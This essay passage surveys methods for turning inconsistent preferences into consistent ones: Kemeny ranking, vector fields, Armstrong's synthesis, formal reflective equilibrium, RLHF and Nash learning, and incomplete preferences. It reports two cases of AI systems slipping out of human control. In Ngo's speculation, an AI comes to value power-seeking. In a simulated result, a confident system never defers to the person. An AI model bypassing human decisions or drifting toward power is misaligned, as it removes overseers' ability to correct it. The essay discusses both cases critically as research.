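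Kemeny optimisation instead chooses the ranking that overrules the smallest total strength of preference. It would keep A in first place here, and in the earlier example it would reverse only the weak preference for C over A. But it takes far too long to compute when there are many options. The repair with the fewest changes also may not be unique. The pseudonymous writer niplav wrote a program to find such repairs, and reports in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* that it often finds several equally good ones. In a summary of the same project, niplav (2023) compared two repair methods on seven criteria and found that two of the criteria were incompatible.

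The amount of inconsistency also depends on how we measure strength. If we average the differences between the plans' scores for lives, fairness and promises, every plan ties and there is no inconsistency. If we instead count how many values favour each plan, the official's preferences form a circle again and are 100% cyclic. Jiang and colleagues list both measures as reasonable choices.

### Preferences as arrows on a map

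*Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* (Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain, 2020) applies a similar idea to values that vary continuously. It draws possible states of the world as points on a map, for instance with wealth along one axis and security along the other. An arrow at each point shows which way the person would like to move and how strongly.

If the preferences are consistent, all the arrows point uphill on some landscape, and the height of the landscape is the person's utility function. If the arrows swirl, no landscape fits them, because someone could keep walking uphill and arrive back where they started. Aird and Shovelain suggest using a theorem from physics to split the arrows into an uphill part and a swirling part, then keeping only the uphill part. They hadn't yet tried this. In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy proposed finding the landscape whose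 slopes differ least from the arrows, again measured by squared error. This would work in any number of dimensions under suitable conditions.

Nobody can report an arrow for every point on the map, so most arrows have to be guessed. In one example, Alice's preferences among four cars form a cycle. Aird and Shovelain place the cars on a map by weight and sportiness, then fill in the remaining arrows to predict what she would think of other cars. They acknowledge that many sets of arrows would fit the four cars about equally well but give different predictions. People may also disagree about the axes of a moral map, such as whether animal suffering should be one.

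Another commenter, Linda Linsefors, objected that it can be reasonable to want to move in a circle. Someone might want company after a week alone and solitude after a week of company, and enjoy the alternation. Removing the swirl would remove the alternation they want. Linsefors would remove circles only from preferences between complete histories of the world, but wasn't sure what an arrow would mean there. As with Maurice's holidays, whether the preferences are inconsistent depends on how we describe the outcomes.

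### Weighing goals and attitudes to goals

A list of comparisons leaves out people's opinions about their own preferences. Stuart Armstrong made these opinions central to a method developed in 2018 and 2019. Behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what someone wants, so the method starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Each has a weight that measures how strongly the person holds it.

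In the 2018 version, an AI system estimates the weight of each of a person's values, and how far each value supports or rejects each possible goal. It then adds up the results for every goal:

weight of goal = Σ (weight of value) × (support for the goal)

The sum runs over the person's values. Support ranges from 1 for a value that fully supports the goal to −1 for one that fully opposes it. If the sum is negative, the goal's weight is 0.

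Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon and wants to be slim. Suppose the liking for bacon has a weight of 40 and the wish to be slim has a weight of 60. If the person must choose between eating bacon freely and staying slim, the wish to be slim is stronger. Now suppose they also think, with a weight of 30, that they shouldn't worry about their body weight. This lowers the weight of the wish to be slim from 60 to 30, so the liking for bacon is now stronger.

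Rejecting a goal is different from wanting its opposite. Someone who doesn't want to worry about their weight isn't trying to get fatter. In Armstrong's method, wanting to be heavier is a separate goal, which counts as negative slimness when the goals are added up. The table shows the final weight on slimness, starting from 60:

| Added value | With a weight of 30 | With a weight of 80 |
|---|---|---|
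| "I don't want to worry about my weight" | 30 | 0 |
| "I want to be heavier" | 30 | −20 |

At a weight of 30, the two values have the same effect. At 80, the first makes the person indifferent to slimness, while the second makes them try to gain weight. The same distinction applies to moral views. Someone who has stopped believing in family honour doesn't therefore want to disgrace their family.

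### Questions the person hasn't considered

A value that someone has never thought about has a weight of zero, although they might come to hold it strongly. Suppose the person learns that liposuction would let them be slim and eat bacon. They will oppose it if they first hear of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but won't mind it if they first hear of it as an efficient solution.

In 2018, Armstrong proposed averaging a person's views across possible futures in which they think about the question, excluding futures in which the AI has steered them. If the person would oppose liposuction with a weight of 50 in half of these futures and wouldn't mind it in the other half, the objection gets a weight of 25. The person may never hold this averaged view. The average also depends on which futures are included. Armstrong called this choice vitally important but left it open.

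The same averaging handles predictable changes of mind. Armstrong's formula discounts later views, at a suggested rate of 0.1% a day. If the young Russian socialist expects to lose his ideals in five years, those ideals get about 84% of the weight and his later views get 16%. A different rate would give a different split, and it is hard to see what could make any particular rate correct.

In 2019 Armstrong switched to using the views a person holds at roughly one moment. His method would use short hypothetical questions to bring out opinions the person hadn't yet formed, but would exclude long conversations because they could create new ones.

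### Meta-preferences and arbitrary choices

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the method to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has meta-preferences, which change the weights of its other preferences. One meta-preference is that the robot should treat eggs and cubes symmetrically. This meta-preference moves the weights of the preferences about eggs and cubes towards each other, but by no more than its own weight.

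In the same way, suppose a parent gives the older child's happiness a weight of 60 and the younger child's a weight of 40. If the parent also wishes to treat them equally, and that wish has a weight of 5, these weights become 55 and 45. If the wish has a weight of 10 or more, the two weights become equal.

A person can also have preferences about the method itself. The robot prefers to give less weight to preferences that vary with the wording of the question, so the method subtracts each weight's standard deviation from its average. A preference with an average weight of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 would count as 30. This is a sensible way to treat framing effects for someone who agrees that wording shouldn't matter.

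Other parts of the method are harder to justify. The robot dislikes each step an egg moves along the belt, but has no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs on the floor. The method has to put both on one scale, so it gives the two groups the same average score. If the belt had five positions and each step cost 1 point, the positions would score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the floor would score 0. The robot would then have a reason to move eggs from the floor to the start of the belt, although it had no such preference before.

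A reader of an earlier draft pointed out a more serious case. Someone might have one set of preferences about life in a society where everybody's needs are met and another about life in extreme poverty, without having compared the two. Giving both sets the same average value would treat life in extreme poverty as being, on average, as good as life in the other society.

Armstrong wanted an adequate method rather than an elegant one, and accepted that many of its details were arbitrary. He hoped they wouldn't matter much, because the calculation includes all of a person's preferences. A strong general preference against killing everyone, for example, should outweigh any strange results elsewhere. This is reassuring about disasters that people already have clear views on, but much less so about open moral questions. One reader objected that someone can value positive conscious experiences without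 knowing which physical systems have them, and that extending such a preference to every possible world is a philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this.

### Values that refer to each other

Meta-preferences can also form circles. Suppose someone gives discipline a weight of 60 and spontaneity a weight of 40, and each value includes a complete rejection of the other. Armstrong's 2018 solution was to go through the values one at a time, adjust each by those already processed, and average the results over every possible order:

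| | Discipline | Spontaneity |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline first | 60 | 0 |
| Spontaneity first | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

In each row, the value that comes first keeps its full weight and reduces the other, though never below zero. Averaging removes the effect of order, but a mathematical convention has changed the ratio of the person's two weights from 3:2 to 2:1. In the 2019 version, Armstrong mostly avoided these circles by arranging preferences in levels, so that each preference could refer only to those on lower levels.

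In some cases, neither solution works. Many people would reject an account of their values just because it came from a machine. No conclusion can satisfy someone whose values include "whatever the system concludes about me is wrong." Armstrong left this problem open, but thought that people might accept the result more readily if they helped construct it.

### Fitting principles to judgements

Moral philosophers have long used a different approach, adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they reach reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgements are the moral views a person actually holds, at any level of generality, and principles are attempts to represent those views.

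Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this idea into a model that a computer can run. Their test example uses seven abstract sentences, which we can replace with moral ones:

1. Always save the most lives.
2. Always keep promises.
3. If there are no promises to keep, treat the larger group first.
4. Break a promise to a patient if that saves five more lives.
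5. Keep a promise if that also saves the most lives.
6. Keep a promise to a dying friend even if that costs two lives.
7. Keep a promise if no lives are at stake.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5, and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, and contradicts 4.

A person's commitments are the sentences they currently accept or reject. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the list, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves. The model uses three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

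- Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence the theory settles but the person has no view on.
- Systematicity is higher when few principles have many implications.
- Faithfulness measures how much of the person's starting point survives. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment they have dropped or reversed, but none for new commitments.

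Account and faithfulness are both calculated as 1 − (total penalty / number of sentences)². Systematicity is 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / size of content)². In the main example, the overall score is

0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The person first adopts the theory with the highest overall score given their current commitments, then adopts the commitments with the highest overall score given that theory. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything.

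### Two starting points

Suppose the official starts out accepting sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5. These conflict, because someone who always keeps promises can't break one to save five lives. The two leading principles compare as follows:

| | "Always save the most lives" | "Always keep promises" |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments contradicted | 1 | 1 |
| Commitments not implied | 0 | 1 |
| Sentences settled without a prior view | 2 | 3 |
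| Total penalty | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Account | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Both theories have a single principle, so each has a systematicity of 1. The official adopts "always save the most lives". In the next step, they reject "always keep promises", which raises account to 1 and lowers faithfulness only to 0.98. The process then stops. The contradiction is gone, and the official still accepts sentences 3, 4 and 5.

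The second starting point has a less welcome result. Suppose the official accepts sentences 3 to 7. These don't conflict, since someone might think that keeping a promise is as important as saving three lives. But neither principle covers all five judgements, so the procedure changes them anyway:

1. Two theories tie for the highest score. One combines sentences 2 and 3, and the other combines 1 and 7. The computer chooses at random, and suppose it picks 2 and 3.
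2. The official accepts everything this theory implies, and so no longer thinks they should break a promise to save five lives.
3. The theory drops sentence 3, because a single principle is more systematic. This would have lowered account by 0.09 at the start, but now lowers it by only 0.02, because everything else fits.
4. The official stops having a view on sentence 3.

The official now believes that they should always keep promises. If the computer had picked the other theory, which had the same overall score, the official would now believe that they should always save the most lives. The official lost two of five compatible judgements because simplicity has more than half the weight, and the computer's random choice between the theories determined which two.

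The tie depends on the starting point. If the official had initially rejected sentence 6 instead of accepting it, "always save the most lives" would have been the only winner.

### Does the process reach a good result?

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends and no step lowers the overall score. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, 95% ended with the highest score possible from that starting point. Three quarters of these were full equilibria, in which the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. Another 500 simulations used their four example starting points with random weights on the three measures. Of these, 88% reached the highest possible score, and 65% of those were full equilibria.

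The procedure usually finds the best state by its own standard, but that standard is open to dispute. Critics have said that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and they don't claim to know the right weights.

The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, though Beisbart and colleagues say different weights would be easy to add. The fixed list of sentences is a harder limitation for moral learning, because a doctor who had never heard of informed consent couldn't discover the idea using this model.

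People who reason the same way might still disagree. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which each person is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how people deliberated.

### Absorbing old values into simpler ones

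People may also move towards simpler values without following any set procedure. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how someone comes to see their earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. In Ngo's clearest example, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions.

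Ngo sees this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. These roughly match systematicity and faithfulness in the model of reflective equilibrium, but Ngo pays more attention than that model does to what happens to the old values. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its consequences, and start lying whenever it is useful. They might still agree that people should usually be honest, but for a different reason, so they would reach different conclusions in new cases.

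Values can also become narrower, as when someone who wanted to do good in general comes to care mainly about one cause. Ngo suggests that the two processes can work together in an AI system. If all but one of its values fit under a single broad value, the remaining one looks disproportionately complicated, and training might remove it. Much the same thing happened when the official lost the rule about treating the larger group first.

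Ngo is mainly concerned with AI systems. For example, a system that values curiosity and access to tools might come to see both as cases of gaining power over the world. Ngo acknowledges that the whole account is very speculative.

One commenter objected that someone who values three things for their own sake has no reason to replace them with a fourth that happens to explain all three. They could instead use the fourth as a shortcut and occasionally check it against the originals. Ngo replied that the original values are often unclear. They may not determine what counts as lying or what to do when two rules conflict, and a broader value can settle these questions.

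But another commenter pointed out that people can deal with conflicts by adding exceptions, as chess players do when they refine their rules with experience. This seems right. Gaps and conflicts give people a reason to extend their values, but not to prefer the simplest extension. For that, they have to want simplicity for its own sake, and often they don't. As Ngo notes, hardly anyone feels a need to systematise their taste in food.

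### Comparing the methods

| | Splitting off the cycle | Armstrong's synthesis | Formal reflective equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the strength of each comparison | weighted preferences, and attitudes to them | judgements, possible principles, and what implies what |
| What it discards | the cyclic part | goals that the person's other values outweigh | judgements that don't fit the chosen principles |
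| Does order matter? | no, but the list of options does | not the order of the values, because of the averaging | yes, when theories tie |

The official's original circle has three equally strong comparisons. Splitting off the cycle gives all three plans the same score. Armstrong's synthesis also gives a tie, unless the official has a meta-preference that changes the weights, such as a wish to put lives first. The model of reflective equilibrium, with the same weights as before and a rule that rankings must be transitive, drops one of the three comparisons at random. A tie seems better here, because the official has given no reason to prefer any of the plans.

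The random choice could also have lasting effects. Beisbart and colleagues always measure faithfulness against the person's initial commitments. If the official instead measured it against the latest result each time they reconsidered the question, faithfulness would favor keeping whichever principle had been chosen at random. Two officials who once agreed about everything could then keep holding opposite principles.

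The 2013 model of moral learning offers a way to avoid choosing at random. The official who accepted sentences 3 to 7 could treat "always save the most lives" and "always keep promises" as two moral hypotheses, each with a probability of 1/2. Suppose each life counts as 1 on the first hypothesis, and keeping a promise counts as 3 on the second. The official should then break a promise to save five lives, because 5 is more than 3, but not to save two. These choices agree with all five of the original judgements. The value of 3 comes from sentences 4 and 6, which imply that a promise is worth more than two lives and less than five. Reflective equilibrium would have reversed one of these judgements, which would have removed the official's only evidence about how promises compare with lives.

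## Preference models that keep the inconsistency

Every repair method turns the official's circular preferences among drug plans into a ranking or a tie. A model could instead store the conflicting comparisons and use them directly to choose actions. Much of the work on such models comes from researchers who train chatbots on human comparisons, because comparisons from many people may not fit a single ranking.

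### One score for every answer

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual training procedure:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same question. For example, a student asks how to email a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology, and the other suggests saying that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.
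3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these comparisons.
4. The developers adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to kidney choices, which predicts a choice between two options using only the difference between their scores. If the fourth step works perfectly, the new probability of an answer with score r is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where a larger β means a heavier penalty. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on Bradley–Terry.

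Because each answer has a single score, the model can't represent a circle, just as a utility function can't. The model also restricts how strong preferences can be. If answer y₁ beats y₂ 88% of the time, and y₂ beats y₃ 88% of the time, each score gap is 2 points, so y₁ has to beat y₃ 98% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that real preferences break these rules, for instance when different attributes matter most in different comparisons.

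### Three consistent people and a circular crowd

As in Condorcet's paradox, a crowd can have circular preferences even if everyone in it is consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three answers:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| Second | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| Third | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

Two of the three people prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. When a model pools their comparisons, each of these preferences holds 2/3 of the time. For example, y₁, y₂ and y₃ could be drug plans A, B and C, which one person ranks by promises, another by fairness and the third by lives.

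If the people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every comparison, and training on its scores does not change the language model's choice among the three answers.

Uneven data can cause larger errors. If nobody compares y₃ with y₁, the reward model has only the other two comparisons, which each imply a reward gap of about 0.69 points. It therefore predicts that people will prefer y₁ to y₃ 80% of the time, but they would do so only 33% of the time.

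Developers could avoid the circle by using only one person's comparisons, but Zeng and colleagues point out that this wastes the rest of the data. They could also try to identify the kinds of people in the crowd, but Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of pairs aren't enough for this, and that people would have to rank three or more answers. For example, a crowd in which everyone has circular preferences, two thirds in one direction and one third in the other, would produce exactly the same pairwise percentages as the three consistent people.

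### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. A preference model learns, for each pair of answers, how likely people are to prefer one to the other. These preferences can be circular, with people tending to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two copies of the language model then play a game in which both answer the same question, and the preference model determines which answer wins.

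The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Raheja and Pochhi give the condition. A policy π* must satisfy, for every other policy π,

P(π* beats π) ≥ P(π beats π*)

This means that π* wins at least half the time against any opponent. The table shows how often each policy in the left column would win in the three-person example:

| | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ |
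|---|---|---|---|
| Always y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each answer 1/3 of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last policy is the only one that never loses more than half the time. The game is a milder form of rock, paper, scissors. In practice, the method also penalises each player for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, so the mixture is exactly even only if there is no penalty or the earlier behaviour was also even.

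The mixture changes when the preferences differ in strength. Suppose the official prefers plan A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and C to A 73% of the time. The equilibrium mixture is then about 38% A, 23% B, and 38% C. Splitting off the cycle gave these same preferences the ranking A, B, C, but here C has as much weight as A because it is the only plan that beats A.

If one option beats all the others, the equilibrium is to choose it every time, and adding a worse one makes no difference. This avoids the problem where including the worst plan changed which plan came first.

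Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text. According to Zeng and colleagues, its summaries won 59.8% of comparisons against those of the same model trained with a reward model. However, the game is harder to solve. Each player can improve by switching to whatever beats the other's current answer, so training can cycle without settling unless the updates are conservative. A later method, EGPO, makes the final version of the model converge to the equilibrium.

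Other successors change the rules of the game. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) mentions one by Pásztor and colleagues in which the second player sees the first player's answer before replying. In the three-person example, the second player could then win 2/3 of the time, because for every answer there is another that beats it.

A circle in a learned preference model could also be the model's own mistake, since its training data cover only a small part of what people might compare. Formenti and colleagues search for such mistakes by training one language model to find rival answers on which several preference models disagree. In small experiments with simulated preferences, this method found more comparisons that the preference models got backwards on average. The search can miss mistakes that all the models share.

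### What the mixture means for one person

Formenti and colleagues argue that a 2/3 preference for y₁ over y₂ should represent one decision maker's degree of confidence in preferring y₁. The usual interpretation is that two thirds of people prefer y₁.

On this reading, the official is 2/3 confident that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. This is coherent, since the official might think it equally likely that lives, fairness or promises are what matters. With equal scale factors, the 2013 model then gives a tie, so the official may pick any of the plans. Under the game, the official should choose by lottery.

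But the lottery protects against an opponent who knows what you will choose, and the official has no such opponent. A lottery could still be fair if each plan helps different patients, but then the reason to use it is fairness, which the preference model doesn't represent. If the official's preferences really are circular, a lottery doesn't resolve the conflict either, because the official still prefers C when the lottery selects plan A.

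The game also leaves out how much is at stake. The diner in the earlier example thinks it 1/3 likely that animals matter, with three times as much at stake if they do. Under the 2013 model, the diner should choose the salad. In the game, the burger wins because the diner is 2/3 confident that it is better, so the equilibrium is to choose it every time. Nash learning needs no scale factors because it depends only on how often one option is better than another, not on how much better it is.

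The preference model is a poor model of moral learning. New comparisons can change its probabilities, but nothing in it distinguishes a change caused by a person hearing a good argument from one caused by a new group of people with different tastes.

### How much doubt a cycle requires

Philosophers have found circles among moral principles as well as among choices. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), discusses several from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. In one of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible principles conflict. With made-up numbers, it goes like this:

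1. Start with a million people whose welfare is 100, which is excellent. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
2. Now give everyone a welfare of 2. If enough people were added, this equal world is at least as good as the unequal one.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
4. But the original million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives at 3.

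The first three steps imply that the final world is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth. Eckersley argues that training a system on human feedback doesn't remove the conflict, because the people giving feedback have the same intuitions. Any utility function the system learns has to violate at least one of those intuitions. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a high-stakes system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

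Eckersley proposes that such systems should be uncertain about the ranking, and proves how uncertain they have to be. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one step of the circle, so the probabilities that each step is wrong must add up to at least 1. At least one step must therefore have a 1/4 or greater chance of being wrong in a circle of four steps, and a 1/3 or greater chance in a circle of three.

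The three-person example is exactly at this limit, since each preference in the circle has a 1/3 chance of being wrong and these chances add up to 1. The official made the three choices 88%, 88% and 73% of the time, so the chances of error add up to only about 0.5. That is past the limit, so those percentages can't be degrees of confidence in different consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues' test for varying moods uses the same arithmetic.

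The system could choose the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. It could also choose at random among options that are likely enough to be best. Either rule can pick the burger for the wrong reason, as the game did, because the probability that one meal is better doesn't include the stakes.

This approach comes closer to moral learning than Nash learning does, because the probabilities depend on the philosophical and practical evidence so far. More evidence can't make all four steps of the circle nearly certain, but it can concentrate the doubt on one of them. Someone might become convinced that enough lives barely worth living are better than a million excellent ones, and then accept the first three steps completely.

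Learning the theorem can also change a person's mind. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of the four steps. Their doubts add up to 40%, but the proof shows that they must add up to at least 100%. This person has learned something about their moral views without observing anything new. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't describe that change, because it assumes that people already know everything their beliefs imply.

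### Leaving comparisons open

The system could also refuse to rank some pairs. Eckersley proves that it would have to leave at least two steps of a circle open. If it accepted the first three steps above and left only the fourth open, those three would still imply that the final world was better than the original, and so settle the comparison it had left open.

The official can therefore keep at most one of the three drug comparisons. For example, they could still prefer plan A to plan B and decline to rank C against either. This preserves more than giving up all three comparisons, but the official still has to decide which one to keep.

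A system with gaps in its ranking also needs a way to act when it faces options it hasn't ranked. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research to rank them. Eckersley doesn't consider any of these ideal.

Eckersley also suggests a looser approach, in which a system that keeps learning stores a sparse, changeable list of comparisons without committing to any overall ranking. Avoiding cycles among these comparisons would be a goal rather than a requirement. The system might have to record its past actions and "regret" those that look worse after further learning. Of these proposals, this is the closest to how people live with unfinished moral views, but Eckersley leaves the details to future work.

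### Sets of utility functions

A set of utility functions, which ranks two options only when all the functions agree, is a systematic way to produce such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives an example with two functions:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| Y | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| Z | 7.25 | 1.79 |

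X and Y are both better than Z, but neither is better than the other. We can't choose Y over X just because it is only slightly worse on the first function and much better on the second. Each function has its own arbitrary scale, so we can't compare the two differences without a scale factor.

Two natural rules can narrow the list when every option has to be evaluated with the functions. The first keeps each option that no other option beats on all the functions, and the second keeps each option that is best on at least one. The rules can differ on compromises, such as the cheese pizza that was 80% as good as the salad if animals matter and 70% as good as the burger if they don't. The first rule keeps the pizza, but the second discards it. The pizza came out best in the 2013 model at one set of odds, so the second rule can discard the option that a person who weighed the stakes would want.

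A program can learn the functions from choices if people are allowed to select more than one option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports a simulation in which 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover two functions that led to the same choices as the originals.

But if the official has one function each for lives, fairness and promises, no plan beats another on all three, so the circle disappears along with all the official's comparisons. Sets also fail to capture some moral learning. The diner's confidence that animals matter can rise from 20% to 33% without changing the set, because it still contains one function for each hypothesis. The set changes only when the diner rules out a hypothesis or thinks of a new one. Adding probabilities would fix this, but it would also bring back most of the 2013 model.

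### What happens when people have to choose

Researchers who collect comparisons usually make people pick one of two options. The same paper argues that this forced choice can make a rational person look irrational.

Suppose the official cares about lives and promises and can't rank two plans, but has to choose. The official settles the matter with a rough weight on lives, which averages 0.55 but varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rest of the weight goes to promises. Now consider two pairs of plans:

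- Plan D is better than E by 4 on lives but worse by 6 on promises. The official chooses D whenever the weight on lives is above 0.6, which happens about 31% of the time.
- Plan F is worse than G by 0.5 on both values. The official never chooses F, whatever the weight.

At the average weight, D is 0.5 points behind E, and F is 0.5 points behind G, so a Bradley–Terry model would have to predict the same percentage for both pairs. An observer using the model will treat the official's changing answers about D and E as mistakes, although the official was completely reliable whenever the two values agreed. Some of the unstable answers about hard kidney cases could have the same cause, but near-ties would also explain them.

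Suppose an AI system that helps the official can act immediately, do nothing, or let the official decide. The paper proves that if the system is certain what the official wants and thinks the official makes mistakes, letting the official decide is never the best option. By the system's estimate, the official's decision could only make the outcome worse. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a system that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utility function never let the person decide.

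The paper proposes letting people answer that they can't compare the options. Letting a rational person decide is then never worse than the alternatives. The system will sometimes be unable to rank its own options, and will probably ask for help more often. The paper also calls the current way of training AI systems on human preferences flawed from the start. That seems too strong, since its own results show that a system uncertain about what people want may still defer to someone who appears to make mistakes.

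### Shared values with personal weights

The models so far store comparisons or rankings. Another kind describes the values behind them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. Person j's score for an option is

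score_j(option) = Σ w_ij × A_i(option)

A_i measures how well the option serves value i, and w_ij is the weight that person j gives to that value.

In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly longer motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though the city route is better on efficiency, the value with more weight.

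The program learns in two stages. It first learns what each value means from comparisons that concern only that value, such as which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much. The amounts matter because the program later adds the values together. In the second stage, it uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight each person gives each value from what they do.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this with simulated people in two settings. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise had to balance professionalism, which includes avoiding reckless risks, against saving as many people as possible. The program learned the meaning of the two values from 10,000 comparisons. It then inferred the weights that six firefighters gave these values to within about 0.002, and correctly predicted over 99% of their preferences between random courses of action.

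In the second setting, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced their routes perfectly, but it sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It couldn't separate efficiency from sustainability because fast roads also tended to use less fuel. It still predicted this driver's preferences between random routes correctly 95% of the time.

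Moral values can overlap in the same way. If keeping promises almost always saves lives too, an official's decisions reveal little about which one the official cares about. The difference appears only when the values conflict, which is when predicting the official's decision matters most.

This model can explain why a group's pooled preferences are circular even when no member's are. The three people who ranked y₁, y₂ and y₃, for example, could each put all their weight on a different value. But each person's own preferences have to be complete and transitive, so the model can't represent an official whose preferences are circular. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on the context, which would cover someone whose priorities change with the situation, such as a driver who favours efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas.

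The model does distinguish changes in a value's meaning from changes in its weight. When Clara came to think that honesty also forbids misleading people with true statements, the meaning of the value changed. If she had only come to care more about honesty, its weight would have changed. The model can record either change, but not the evidence that might justify it. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, a program trained on a fixed dataset can't adapt to values that evolve.
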